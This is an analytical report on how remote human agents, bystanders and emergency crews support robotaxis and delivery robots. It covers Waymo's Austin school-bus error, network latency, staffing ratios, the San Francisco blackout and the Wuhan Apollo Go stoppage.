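An agent may have a poor view. The three cars that passed between the Waymo car and the bus could have briefly hidden the stop arms, and a strobing light is dark in some video frames. Waymo's agents can rewind the video to check, but this takes time, and the company measures their performance by "correctness and handling time" (Waymo's letter, in the file that opens with Interiano's). An agent who expects a poor score for slowness therefore has a reason not to rewind. Motional also tracks how long its agents take to resolve a request. Neither company told Senator Markey how it weighs speed against accuracy.

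Agents also join each scene partway through, without the warm-up time that Bainbridge's plant operators had. A driver behind the wheel in Austin would probably have watched the bus slow down, switch on its lights and open its doors, but an agent who connected after the bus had stopped would have missed this unless they rewound the video.

The wording may have made things worse, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. Someone in a hurry might also take "signals" to mean the indicators. The car received the same one-word answer in every case. Asking whether a stop arm was extended would have left less room for misunderstanding, and stop arms, unlike the lights, do not flash.

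People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions with less scrutiny than their own ideas, which psychologists call automation bias. The risk is greatest where software presents a plan for approval, as Motional's does, because agreeing takes less effort than working out an alternative. Automation bias seems a poor explanation for the mistake in Austin. The car had already stopped, so an agent inclined to trust it should have leaned towards "Yes". Seeing other drivers pass the bus would have been more likely to mislead the agent.

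Fatigue is harder to assess. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row. May Mobility's agents work just under seven hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's typical shifts last nine hours, including one from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., and its agents can log out whenever they feel tired. Waymo also says that short interactions help limit fatigue. This is plausible, but shorter interactions also mean that agents have to understand more unfamiliar scenes per shift. The agent in Novi answered at 8:55 a.m. local time, but the NTSB does not say when the agent had started work.

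Waymo screens for some of these weaknesses. Applicants must pass colour vision and spatial recognition tests, and agents retrain every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must complete remedial training before returning to work. That is a sensible response to carelessness, but it won't fix a badly worded question, which will mislead the next agent too. Aurora told Markey that it investigates how an error occurred and may then change its software or procedures, which seems more likely to catch a badly worded question.

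### How often agents are wrong

None of the seven companies gave Markey an error rate for its agents. Waymo cited a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification firm, which included a visit of several days to a remote assistance centre. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that its policies and practices followed an industry guide. The audit is some evidence of good training, but it does not show how often agents answer correctly.

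Waymo and Tesla check samples of their agents' work. This should reveal common mistakes, but a small sample can easily miss rare ones. If an auditor checks n randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 correct answers in a row, agents might still be wrong once in every 100. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 answers without finding a mistake. The auditor must also be able to tell when an answer is wrong, which is hard if the car's cameras had a poor view.

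Outsiders learn of mistakes mostly by luck. The bus in Austin had cameras that film drivers who pass its stop arms. Koopman thinks such cameras are the main reason most reports of Waymo cars passing school buses came from Austin, since reports in Atlanta depended on someone happening to see it. If a remote operator gave a wrong answer about a bus without cameras, there might be no record outside Waymo's logs.

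### How much does delay matter?

Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked whether the Austin agent had been working from an outdated picture. The companies have given more figures for latency, the delay between sending something and its arrival, than for any other part of remote work. The table shows the one-way figures from their letters and their later correspondence with his office. The last two columns show how far a car travels during the longest delay listed for it.

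| Company | Typical delay (ms) | Worst case (ms) | Distance at 10 mph (m) | Distance at 65 mph (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | Not published | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | Not published | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not published | 1.3 | 8.7 |
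| Zoox | Not published | 333 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published | – | – |

Some companies disclosed a worst case and others only a typical value, so the table is not a ranking. May Mobility has the longest distances mainly because it disclosed more.

Delay is a serious problem for remote driving because it affects every correction the driver makes. Suppose video takes 150 ms to reach a remote driver and a command takes 150 ms to return. At 10 mph, the driver sees the car about 0.7 m behind its true position, and it travels another 0.7 m before it responds to the steering wheel. The driver's reaction time adds further delay. Because the car doesn't seem to respond at first, the driver may turn the wheel further and then have to correct in the other direction, so the car can start to weave.

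Markey's office warns that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, citing *Teleoperation* (2019), a driving simulator study with 28 participants by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. It then lists the companies' one-way delays, but a remote driver has to cope with the delay in both directions. If the return leg is equally slow, the round trip takes 380 ms for Motional and about 500 ms for Waymo's agents abroad. Both delays would be worrying for remote driving, which neither company does. Tesla's staff do drive cars remotely, but Tesla published no latency figure.

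Network delay matters much less when the operator only gives advice, because the car is usually standing still or driving itself while it waits. Waymo's delay is a tenth of a second longer for agents abroad than for those in the United States, in an exchange that takes several seconds. Markey's office objects that this makes the delay two-thirds longer, but acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has identified a delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

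Latency is also unlikely to explain the agent's answer in Austin. By the time the agent replied, the Waymo car had stopped and four other vehicles had passed the bus. A picture half a second old would almost certainly have shown the stop arms. Only a frozen feed or a delay of many seconds could have hidden them, and the NTSB has reported neither.

A correct answer can still become wrong if the reply is slow. An agent might look at a school bus before its stop arms come out, decide the answer is "No" and send it three seconds later, when the arms are extended. Even a perfect network would not prevent that. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands, which would help if the time limit is short enough, but it did not tell Markey the limit.

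### Crashes with a remote person driving

Tesla's crash reports include two crashes in Austin that happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and did not continue, so the safety monitor on board asked for support. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Tesla recorded a minor injury. In January 2026 another safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.

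Delay may have contributed to both crashes. At 8 or 9 mph, a car travels more than a metre in 300 ms, which could easily be enough to make it hit the kerb during a turn. But a fence and a barricade are both easy to see at close range, so the operators may have had a poor view or misjudged the manoeuvre. Electrek did not report what they could see or how long the delay was.

Delay is a weaker explanation for the Houston crash, in which a remote operator drove a car into a tree stump at 2 mph. At that speed, a car travels only about 27 cm in 300 ms. Tesla described the stump as "hidden", which suggests that the cameras gave the operator a limited view. Somebody standing beside the car might have noticed the stump or walked round to look.

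Crash reports show that remote operators can hit fixed objects at very low speed, even when they start from a standstill, as Tesla's rules require. Electrek observed that every remote intervention in the reports had ended in a collision, but this does not show that remote driving usually goes badly, because crash reports only cover collisions.

### Can a car refuse bad advice?

The companies rely mainly on the car to catch agents' mistakes, and they say it will ignore dangerous advice. But a robotaxi can check advice only against what its own sensors and software detect, and it requests help when those leave it uncertain.

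The car's ability to reject an unsafe path is most convincing as a safeguard when the remote agent only suggests the path, but even then it fails if the car cannot detect the obstacle. In May 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove itself into a thin metal chain across the entrance to a car park, and another had done the same in Austin eight months earlier. If a remote agent had suggested either route, software that missed the chain would not have rejected the route because of it. The agent might well have missed the chain too, since the video comes from the same cameras.

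It is less clear what protection remains when a person drives remotely. Tesla told Markey that its remote operators work within a "validated safety envelope", and gave as examples a stationary start, limits on speed and acceleration, and checks on the connection and the car's condition. It did not list stopping for obstacles. If Tesla's cars do check for obstacles during a takeover, the check did not prevent the crashes into the fence and the barricade.

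A factual answer is harder to check than a path, but the car can compare it with its own earlier estimate. Take the question of whether a school bus has its signals on. Let a be the probability the car gave to the signals being on before it asked, and e the chance that the agent gives a wrong answer. If the agent says "No", the probability that the signals are on is

a × e / (a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e))

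Suppose agents are wrong 2% of the time. If the car had no idea whether the signals were on (a = 0.5), an agent's "No" leaves a 2% chance that they are. If the car was 90% sure the signals were on, the chance is about 16%. If it was 99% sure, the chance is 67%, so the agent is more likely to be wrong than the car.

A 16% chance is far too high when children may be crossing, and waiting takes only a little time, so the car should stay where it is or ask someone else. If a second agent also said "No" and the two agents' errors were unrelated, the chance would fall to about 0.4%. But their errors might be related, because both would read the same question and watch the same video. A passing car, for example, could hide the stop arms from both agents.

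Waymo's cars may already weigh answers in this way. If so, the Austin car could have gone wrong in at least two ways. Its software may have had low confidence in whether the signals were on before the agent answered, in which case it would have been reasonable to accept a "No" from a usually reliable agent. Or it may have had fairly high confidence that they were on and given the agent's answer too much weight. Waymo could fix the second problem by changing how its software combines the two judgements, but the first would require better perception or better answers. The car's logs should show which problem occurred, but the NTSB has not yet published their contents.

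## How many people support a fleet, and what if many robots ask at once?

A remote operator's correct answer is of little use if it arrives after the robotaxi has blocked a junction for half an hour. How long a car waits depends on how many other cars are asking for help and how many operators are free to reply. Companies publish little about either number, and much of what outsiders know comes from a Senate hearing and an investigation in February 2026.

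At a Senate commerce committee hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the company's remote assistance agents work in the Philippines. Senator Edward J. Markey opened an investigation on 3 February by sending seven companies 14 questions, including how often people help the vehicles, how many people do this work and where they are. In its report on the replies, his office complained of "a stunning lack of transparency".

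### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to say how many people it had on duty. It wrote in its letter of 17 February that about 70 were working worldwide at any given time. They supported more than 3,000 cars in six American cities, which drove over 4 million miles and provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Waymo wrote on its website the same day that the 70 include its Event Response Team. That team also deals with collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 people were free to answer routine requests for help from the cars.

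Waymo's agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half are in the Philippines, but the share among agents on duty may vary with the hour. Waymo's fleet has grown since February, to 4,488 cars in its November recall reports, so the February staffing figures may be out of date.

The other six companies gave no headcounts and, at most, named locations. Aurora has specialists in Texas and Pittsburgh, Tesla has centres in Austin and Palo Alto, and Motional runs everything from Las Vegas. May Mobility said only that it employs "a relatively small number" of agents in Michigan.

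Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, raised concerns about Waymo's overseas staff, Reuters reported. Markey's office objected to the longer network delay, the possibility that foreign law would govern data security, and the staff's lack of American driving licences. Waymo requires these agents to hold a Philippine licence, have a clean driving record and speak good English, and it trains them in local road rules.

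The licence objection has some merit, because agents answer questions about American rules and signals that a driving test in Manila probably doesn't cover. But an agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus. One case isn't enough to tell whether overseas or American agents make more mistakes, and Waymo has not published error rates for either group.

### Why the companies withhold how often they help

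Waymo told Markey that its request rates would reveal its engineering progress and expansion plans to competitors. It also listed its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, although the same letter gave the total numbers of agents and cars. Presumably it meant the ratio of agents to cars on the road at a given hour, which can't be calculated from those totals. Tesla also cited trade secrets, and Nuro added that details could compromise security and privacy.

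May Mobility wrote that published figures could mislead because its request rate changes quickly as the software improves and companies have no standard way to count. One company might indeed count every request, while another counts only those that a person answered. A shared definition would solve the counting problem, and California has already written one for a related event. It defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help.

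Aurora replied that the frequency "varies" and offered a private briefing. Motional gave percentages without totals, and Zoox described its procedures but gave no figure.

Markey argues that companies should disclose how often their vehicles need help, because frequent help would undermine their claims about autonomy and because lawmakers and the public need that number to judge safety. His office pressed Tesla hardest, because its staff can drive the cars remotely and because it used the name "Full Self-Driving" to sell a system that needs constant supervision.

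Counting how often cars need help would show how vulnerable a fleet is to a shortage of help, though it would not change a car's automation level. If nobody replies, a car that needs an answer every two miles will soon be stuck, while one that needs an answer every 200 miles will probably finish its trip.

San Francisco has asked for the number, length and location of robotaxi stoppages so that it can plan for disasters. It made the request in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state commission that licenses robotaxi rides. A company has a weaker case for withholding where its cars blocked a public road than for withholding its staffing costs.

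### Clues from Cruise and China

Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, wrote in November 2023 that remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time in complex city driving. The company said that a session took place every four to five miles and that it had about one remote agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Vogt added that the cars resolved many of these sessions before a person had looked at them. Waymo now says the same about its own cars' requests.

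Those figures are consistent with each other. If each car needs an agent 2% of the time, 15 cars keep one agent busy for 30% of a shift. At 4% and 20 cars, the agent is busy for 80% of it, which leaves little capacity for an hour with more requests than usual. The figures describe 2023 software at a company that no longer runs robotaxis, so they don't show how often a Waymo car needs help today.

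In China, regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, a website that tracks improvements in living standards. It attributes the rule to concern about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs. Regulators have since loosened the rule. Pony.ai, one of the largest Chinese robotaxi companies, told investors in early 2025 that it had reached one operator per 20 cars and aimed for one per 30 by the end of that year.

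One person could plausibly watch three moving cars at once. Nobody can watch 20, so with one person per 20 cars, most of the cars must be driving unobserved most of the time. But a ratio set by regulators only shows how many staff were legally required, which may differ from how many were needed to support the cars. A company may also keep spare staff for emergencies.

### A ceiling on answered requests

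Waymo's totals give only an upper limit on how often people help its cars. The cars drive four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. If all 70 agents worked without a pause and spent 20 seconds on each request, they would answer 12,600 requests an hour, or one for every 1.9 miles driven. The limit depends heavily on how long an answer takes, which Waymo describes only as "seconds".

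| Time per answer | Most answers 70 agents could give in an hour | Miles driven per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50,400 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 12,600 | 1.9 |
| 60 seconds | 4,200 | 5.7 |
| 3 minutes | 1,400 | 17 |

Each row gives an upper limit on how often Waymo's agents answer, and the true rate could be far lower. If agents took 20 seconds per request but were busy for only a tenth of their time, they would answer once every 19 miles. These limits don't apply to the number of requests the cars send, because the cars resolve most of them before anyone replies.

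We can calculate a second upper limit without guessing how long agents take to answer. With seventy people on duty at all times, agents work 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly trips, that is about 106 seconds per trip, including time agents spend waiting for work. So people cannot be secretly driving Waymo's cars remotely for more than a small part of an ordinary taxi ride.

Human Progress argued that 70 agents for 3,000 Waymo cars shows that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations by itself. That is right if it means moment-to-moment driving, but it doesn't follow that the cars rarely need help. The same staffing is compatible with agents answering a car every two miles or every 200 miles.

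### How many cars can one person support?

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out. They calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long each piece of help takes:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a robotaxi drives for 10 minutes between requests and each request takes an agent 20 seconds. The fan-out, or number of cars one agent can support, is (600 + 20) / 20 = 31. If each request took a minute, the fan-out would fall to 11. A company can therefore support more cars per person either by reducing how often its cars need help or by making each request quicker to answer.

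The formula assumes that each car asks for help just as the agent finishes with the previous one. Real requests arrive irregularly, so a company that staffed exactly to the fan-out would keep many of its cars waiting. The fan-out is an upper limit on how many cars one person can support, and the table above gives the equivalent limit for the whole team.

Both times can also change together. In a power cut, the same cars might need help every 2 minutes, and each request might take an agent 40 seconds because the streets are dark and crowded. The fan-out is then (120 + 40) / 40 = 4 cars per agent. Seventy agents who could have supported 2,170 cars that morning could support only 280.

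### Why averages mislead

Another example, again with invented demand, shows what happens to the cars beyond that limit. Suppose 70 agents take a minute per request, so they can answer 4,200 an hour. On an ordinary day 1,800 requests arrive each hour, and agents are idle more than half the time. Then 6,300 arrive in a single hour. By the end of that hour 2,100 cars are waiting, and the agents will need 30 minutes to reach the newest. Even if demand returns to normal at once, clearing the backlog takes another 52 minutes.

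The daily average would not show any of this. With 23 ordinary hours and one bad one, the mean is just under 2,000 requests an hour, less than half of what the agents can handle, so a manager who looked only at that figure would conclude that the team had more people than it needed.

Chance alone would almost never produce such an hour. When thousands of cars ask for help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van in one street and a row of cones in another, the hourly total stays close to its average. If 1,800 requests are expected, an hour with more than about 1,930 would be rare. A large shared pool of agents benefits from this steadiness, which is why one person can support so many cars on a normal day. A blackout, flood or earthquake removes that benefit by giving every car in a district the same reason to ask at the same time.

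A real queue would differ from this one. Cars that find their own answer would drop out, which would shorten the wait. But a car that must not move until someone replies would stay in the queue, and if it is blocking a lane, the cars behind it may ask for help too. Smith, the legal scholar who wrote about Waymo's traffic jams, had observed poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry. He speculated that these could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

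The order of replies also matters. If ten robotaxis are stuck in a line, answering the fourth car doesn't help until the first three have moved. A system that treats each request separately and takes the oldest first may spend its agents' time on cars that are still blocked.

Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and responds to overload by calling in more people, moving work to another centre or offering fewer robotaxis. Reducing the number of cars is a sensible precaution if the company does it early, because any cars still out when the streets jam have to drive through the traffic to return to the depot.

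### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo told the state commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

The cars treated dark signals as four-way stops, but some waited for an agent's confirmation before crossing. Waymo explained three days later that it had introduced these checks early in its service "out of an abundance of caution". They had worked during smaller outages, and Waymo kept them as the fleet grew.

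Waymo says the first hours of the power outage went well. At about 3 p.m. it began calling some cars back because its premises had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its ride service and tried to park its cars or return them to depots.

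City records suggest that the trouble started earlier and lasted longer. When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., a Waymo car was blocking the road. Between about 3 p.m. and about 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41.

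SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. An empty car returning to a depot still has to cross dark junctions, and it needs the same confirmation as a car with a passenger. The city thinks its count is too low because its staff were busy with the emergency and had little time to record what robotaxis were doing.

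Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers to first responders on the hotline. A blackout produces calls from cars, riders and dispatchers at the same time, so a company that plans staffing for each group separately may count the same staff twice.

Waymo's cars had 1,593 stoppage events, each lasting at least two minutes. In more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and crews had to fetch the rest. Waymo said heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops, so the total doesn't measure how many cars were stuck at dark signals. Waymo did not publish how long the stops lasted, and the 96% could include cars that waited an hour before driving on.

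The county transportation authority, SFCTA, overstated the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500 by counting each stop as a separate car. The area had only 829 cars, so many must have stopped more than once.

### What overwhelmed the agents?

The day's total workload doesn't seem large enough to explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If every crossing had needed one check lasting a full minute, the work would have come to about 117 hours. Spread evenly over the 11 hours to 11 p.m., that would have kept only 10 or 11 agents busy. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty two months later, but it has not disclosed how many were working that Saturday evening or how many of those were helping cars in other cities.

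So the requests must have arrived close together, or taken much longer than a minute each, or something else must have slowed the replies. Waymo blamed a "concentrated spike" in requests. This is plausible, because if half the checks had fallen within a single hour, they would have occupied 58 people on top of the normal work for the rest of the fleet. The surge began around sunset, and darkness may have made unlit signals harder to detect and the junctions harder for agents to judge, but Waymo has not given this as a cause.

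In the first days, a Waymo spokesperson also blamed the outage's "impact on local connectivity", according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, an article from The San Francisco Standard. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the slow replies to the volume of requests and did not mention the network. Both may have contributed, since a weak connection would make each session longer and reduce the number of cars an agent can help.

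Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reported that Koopman, the self-driving safety engineer, called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems fair, since the cars' driving software mostly coped with dark signals. The failure was in a rule that made a car send a question to a person under exactly the conditions that would trigger the same question from hundreds of cars. Waymo could have foreseen this by multiplying the size of its fleet by the number of traffic lights in a district.

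Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably a better description than Level 4 for a car that waits for help by pausing in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not. A junction full of traffic is a poor place for the safe stop that Level 4 requires. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who founded iRobot, added that a single stalled Waymo is a minor nuisance because drivers go round it, but that several together seriously obstruct traffic. Smith had noticed in the pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others.

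At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised to the city's supervisors. Its representatives declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, its ratio of remote operators to cars, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Without those answers, the city can't tell whether the next large outage would cause the same problems.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some cars stood in fast lanes or on elevated expressways with their hazard lights flashing.

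The next day, police called the event a suspected "system failure", reported no injuries and said that the investigation was continuing. The usually cited figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, not from the police statement, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reported that other drivers ran into the back of several stopped cars and that some passengers waited nearly two hours.

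One of those passengers, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated stretch of the city's Third Ring Road. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Lu called customer service repeatedly and got no reply. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could have opened the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded.

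Passengers had very different experiences of that system. TechNode wrote that the SOS buttons failed. Another passenger, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), pressed the button after ten minutes and reached a person within seconds. That person also mentioned a network fault, offered a refund and told the passenger to get out. As in San Francisco, some people probably got through early and others had to wait in a queue.

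Baidu has said very little in public. Its customer service confirmed the next day that Apollo Go had suspended all driverless rides in Wuhan. On the 18 May earnings call, chief executive Robin Li did not mention Wuhan in his prepared remarks. He spoke of "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" and called Apollo Go's safety record industry leading, according to Baidu's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

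Others tried to explain the stoppage. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once pointed to a breakdown in communication with Baidu's central computers rather than a fault in the driving software. TechNode's analysts suggested either a cloud communication problem or a weakness in the algorithms. In July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a 凤凰网科技 article marking 100 days since the stoppage, stated as fact that the cars had stopped where they were because they had lost contact with the cloud, but named no source. In September, FintecDaily referred to a large-scale cloud failure in the same sentence that reported Baidu's silence about the cause.

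The theory may well be right. It explains why cars in different parts of the city stopped together, and it fits what passengers heard from the voice message and the customer service worker. But a company might use a vague phrase like "network issue" for almost any fault. A bad software update or a corrupted map sent to many cars would also stop them at the same time. Baidu had already suspended rides in Wuhan over a map fault in August 2024.

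The number of cars is another reason for caution. A summary on Caixin Global's site, labeled as AI-generated, put the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars in late 2024. If only about 100 stopped, a complete loss of the cloud would not easily explain why others kept going. But the officer's figure was a minimum, and many cars may have been parked at that hour.

If the cars did lose their connection, extra remote staff would not have helped, because no answer could have reached the cars. In San Francisco, the cars could reach Waymo's agents but had to wait for them, so more agents or fewer questions would have shortened the delay. The safety of a disconnected car depends on where its own software stops it. Zhu thought the cars should have pulled over to the roadside instead of halting in live lanes.

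Robotaxi companies had already had a similar warning. On 28 June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars in San Francisco lost contact with the company's servers and were also unable to move for long periods. It was one of at least four such failures in about two months, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, a summary of reporting by Wired.

China suspended new permits for Level 4 vehicles after the Wuhan outage, Bloomberg reported in *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Robotaxi authorisations were in force again by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). Apollo Go's cars returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August. The city's transport bureau had promised on 2 April to publish its findings, but FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed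 what went wrong or what it had changed. Apollo Go's user terms now list network failures, lost communications and power cuts among the risks that a passenger accepts by booking a ride.

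## What do bystanders, riders and emergency crews do for robots that are stuck?

When a remote operator can't free a stuck robot, someone nearby has to help. A passenger, police officer or tow truck driver may help a robotaxi, while delivery robots usually get help from passers-by. Researchers know most about this second kind of help because delivery robots travel slowly enough to follow on foot.

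### Delivery robots in the snow

Starship Technologies runs six-wheeled delivery robots in Estonia, Britain and the United States. The robots are about knee-high and weigh roughly 35 kg. In December 2021, Anna Dobrosovestnova spent four days observing them in Tallinn, Estonia, where heavy snow covered the streets on two of the days. *With a Little Help of Humans* (Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, 2022) first reported the results, and her doctoral thesis, *Inconsequential Encounters* (Dobrosovestnova, 2025), covers them in more detail.

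She saw people help a robot five times. In three cases the robot was stuck in snow, and someone cleared a path with a foot or gently pushed the robot. In the other two cases, one person lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's way and another pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing.

She also collected 194 social media posts about the robots. Many people called them cute, and several described rescuing one. One person wrote that a robot stuck in the snow had asked for help in a synthesised voice, and another wondered whether a low-wage worker had been speaking through it. Some thought people should leave stuck robots alone so that the developers would find out about the problem. If a stranger frees a robot within seconds, the company may indeed never record that it was stuck.

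People helped stuck robots five times in four days, but Dobrosovestnova didn't report how many stuck robots people walked past, so we can't tell how reliably people help. The robots were also still new enough that few people ignored them. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* describes police officers who stopped traffic for a robot that had been stuck in snow at a crossing where no driver would let it pass.

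Some designers want robots to ask bystanders for help more effectively, and *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) proposes playful requests. Dobrosovestnova argues that a company manipulates strangers when it designs its robot to draw free help from them, even if they enjoy helping.

### Help that nobody notices

Most of the help people give delivery robots is less visible than a rescue. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) followed Starship robots in the English towns of Milton Keynes and Northampton and recorded about 12 hours of video over three days. Pelikan also spent a week observing robots in Tallinn.

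Researchers recorded some obvious help, including a pedestrian who stopped to press a crossing button for a robot. Far more often, people adjusted what they were doing and carried on. Two people walking side by side moved into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Another pedestrian turned sideways and lifted a bag to keep clear. A restaurant worker who was putting out traffic cones pulled a trolley back, waited about ten seconds for the robot to pass and put down the next cone.

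Pelikan and colleagues call this "accommodation work", and stress that people who do it don't necessarily accept the robots. A window cleaner in their video stopped working and made room for a robot, which slowed down instead of hurrying through as a person would. The cleaner told it to hurry up and gave it a small kick. Someone who saw only the kick might report it as abuse, although the cleaner had helped the robot first.

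Some stops had no obvious cause. One robot braked so abruptly while crossing markings on the ground that the pedestrian behind it almost tripped. Pelikan and colleagues saw many incidents like this and experienced some themselves. Other robots stood still for 30 seconds to over a minute beside wheelie bins or scaffolding. The study did not cover the remote operators, so it can't show whether software or a person got those robots moving again.

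Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025), in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, analysed how people follow, overtake and cross paths with the robots, and found that pedestrians did more to avoid the robots than the robots did to avoid them. This supports the earlier findings but doesn't independently confirm them, because the recordings come from the same towns and three days of filming.

Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked alongside delivery robots for a week at each of two sites in Seoul, South Korea. The robots had been in service for more than a year, so their novelty had largely worn off. People consistently gave way, while the robots rarely moved aside first and instead sounded a car horn or played the polite request in the paper's title. At the busier site, where many people were looking at their phones or the crowd ahead, pedestrians often noticed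 a knee-high robot only at the last moment. One of the robot companies also had an employee watching its robots from a distance, so some of the help at that site was paid.

These studies describe what people do but not how often they do it. Researchers in three countries found much the same behaviour, though. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a study of cleaning robots in airports, points out that this behaviour fits poorly with the image of delivery robots as fully autonomous and needing no support from people around them.

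### People who can't step aside

Most pedestrians can make room for a robot in a second or two by moving into single file, but a wheelchair user may have no way to make room. *Delivery robots on UK pavements* (2026), a letter from the British walking charity Living Streets to the transport secretary, explains that the robots stay on the pavement, so if one meets a wheelchair user where there is no room to pass and no dropped kerb nearby, neither can get by. A blind person may be stuck in the same way, because guide dogs learn not to lead their owners into the road.

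*Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) observes that delivery robots struggle with many of the same pavement problems as people with mobility disabilities, and can become obstacles themselves.

On 12 September 2025 a Serve Robotics delivery robot repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California. When he sped up to get round it, the robot stopped in front of him and he hit it. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), Chaney said that his scooter had malfunctioned since the crash. His video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, as well as death threats and accusations that he had staged the crash.

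Serve said that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way to them had put the robot in Chaney's way. This looks like a planning failure, because the robot had detected a person but responded wrongly. Serve said the robot then stopped, which the company considers its fail-safe state, because it sensed a pedestrian close by. But a sudden stop is a hazard to someone already moving towards the robot, as it was for the pedestrian who almost tripped in England. Serve said it regretted the incident and would improve the robots' navigation.

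Starship and a deafblind pedestrian give different accounts of how guide dogs respond to the company's robots. Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) states that guide dogs don't react to them at all, citing tests with the charity Guide Dogs UK and a visit to a blind society in Sheffield that two guide dogs attended. Girma (2020), a deafblind disability rights lawyer, writes that her dog tensed when a Starship robot stopped about a foot from his nose in Mountain View, California. She hoped it would recognise a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was. One dog's reaction six years ago doesn't show that the problem is common, but it does contradict Starship's claim. Even if a guide dog stays calm, a stopped robot can still block the way.

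Starship's robots avoid people and obstacles, but the company acknowledges that they can't yet reliably identify a white cane, so they can't determine when to announce themselves to someone who can't see them. Living Streets says that canes and guide dogs don't reliably detect the robots either. Starship has added a humming sound and, for people with some sight, a bright orange flag with lights. When a robot meets a wheelchair on a narrow path, a remote operator reverses the robot out of the way.

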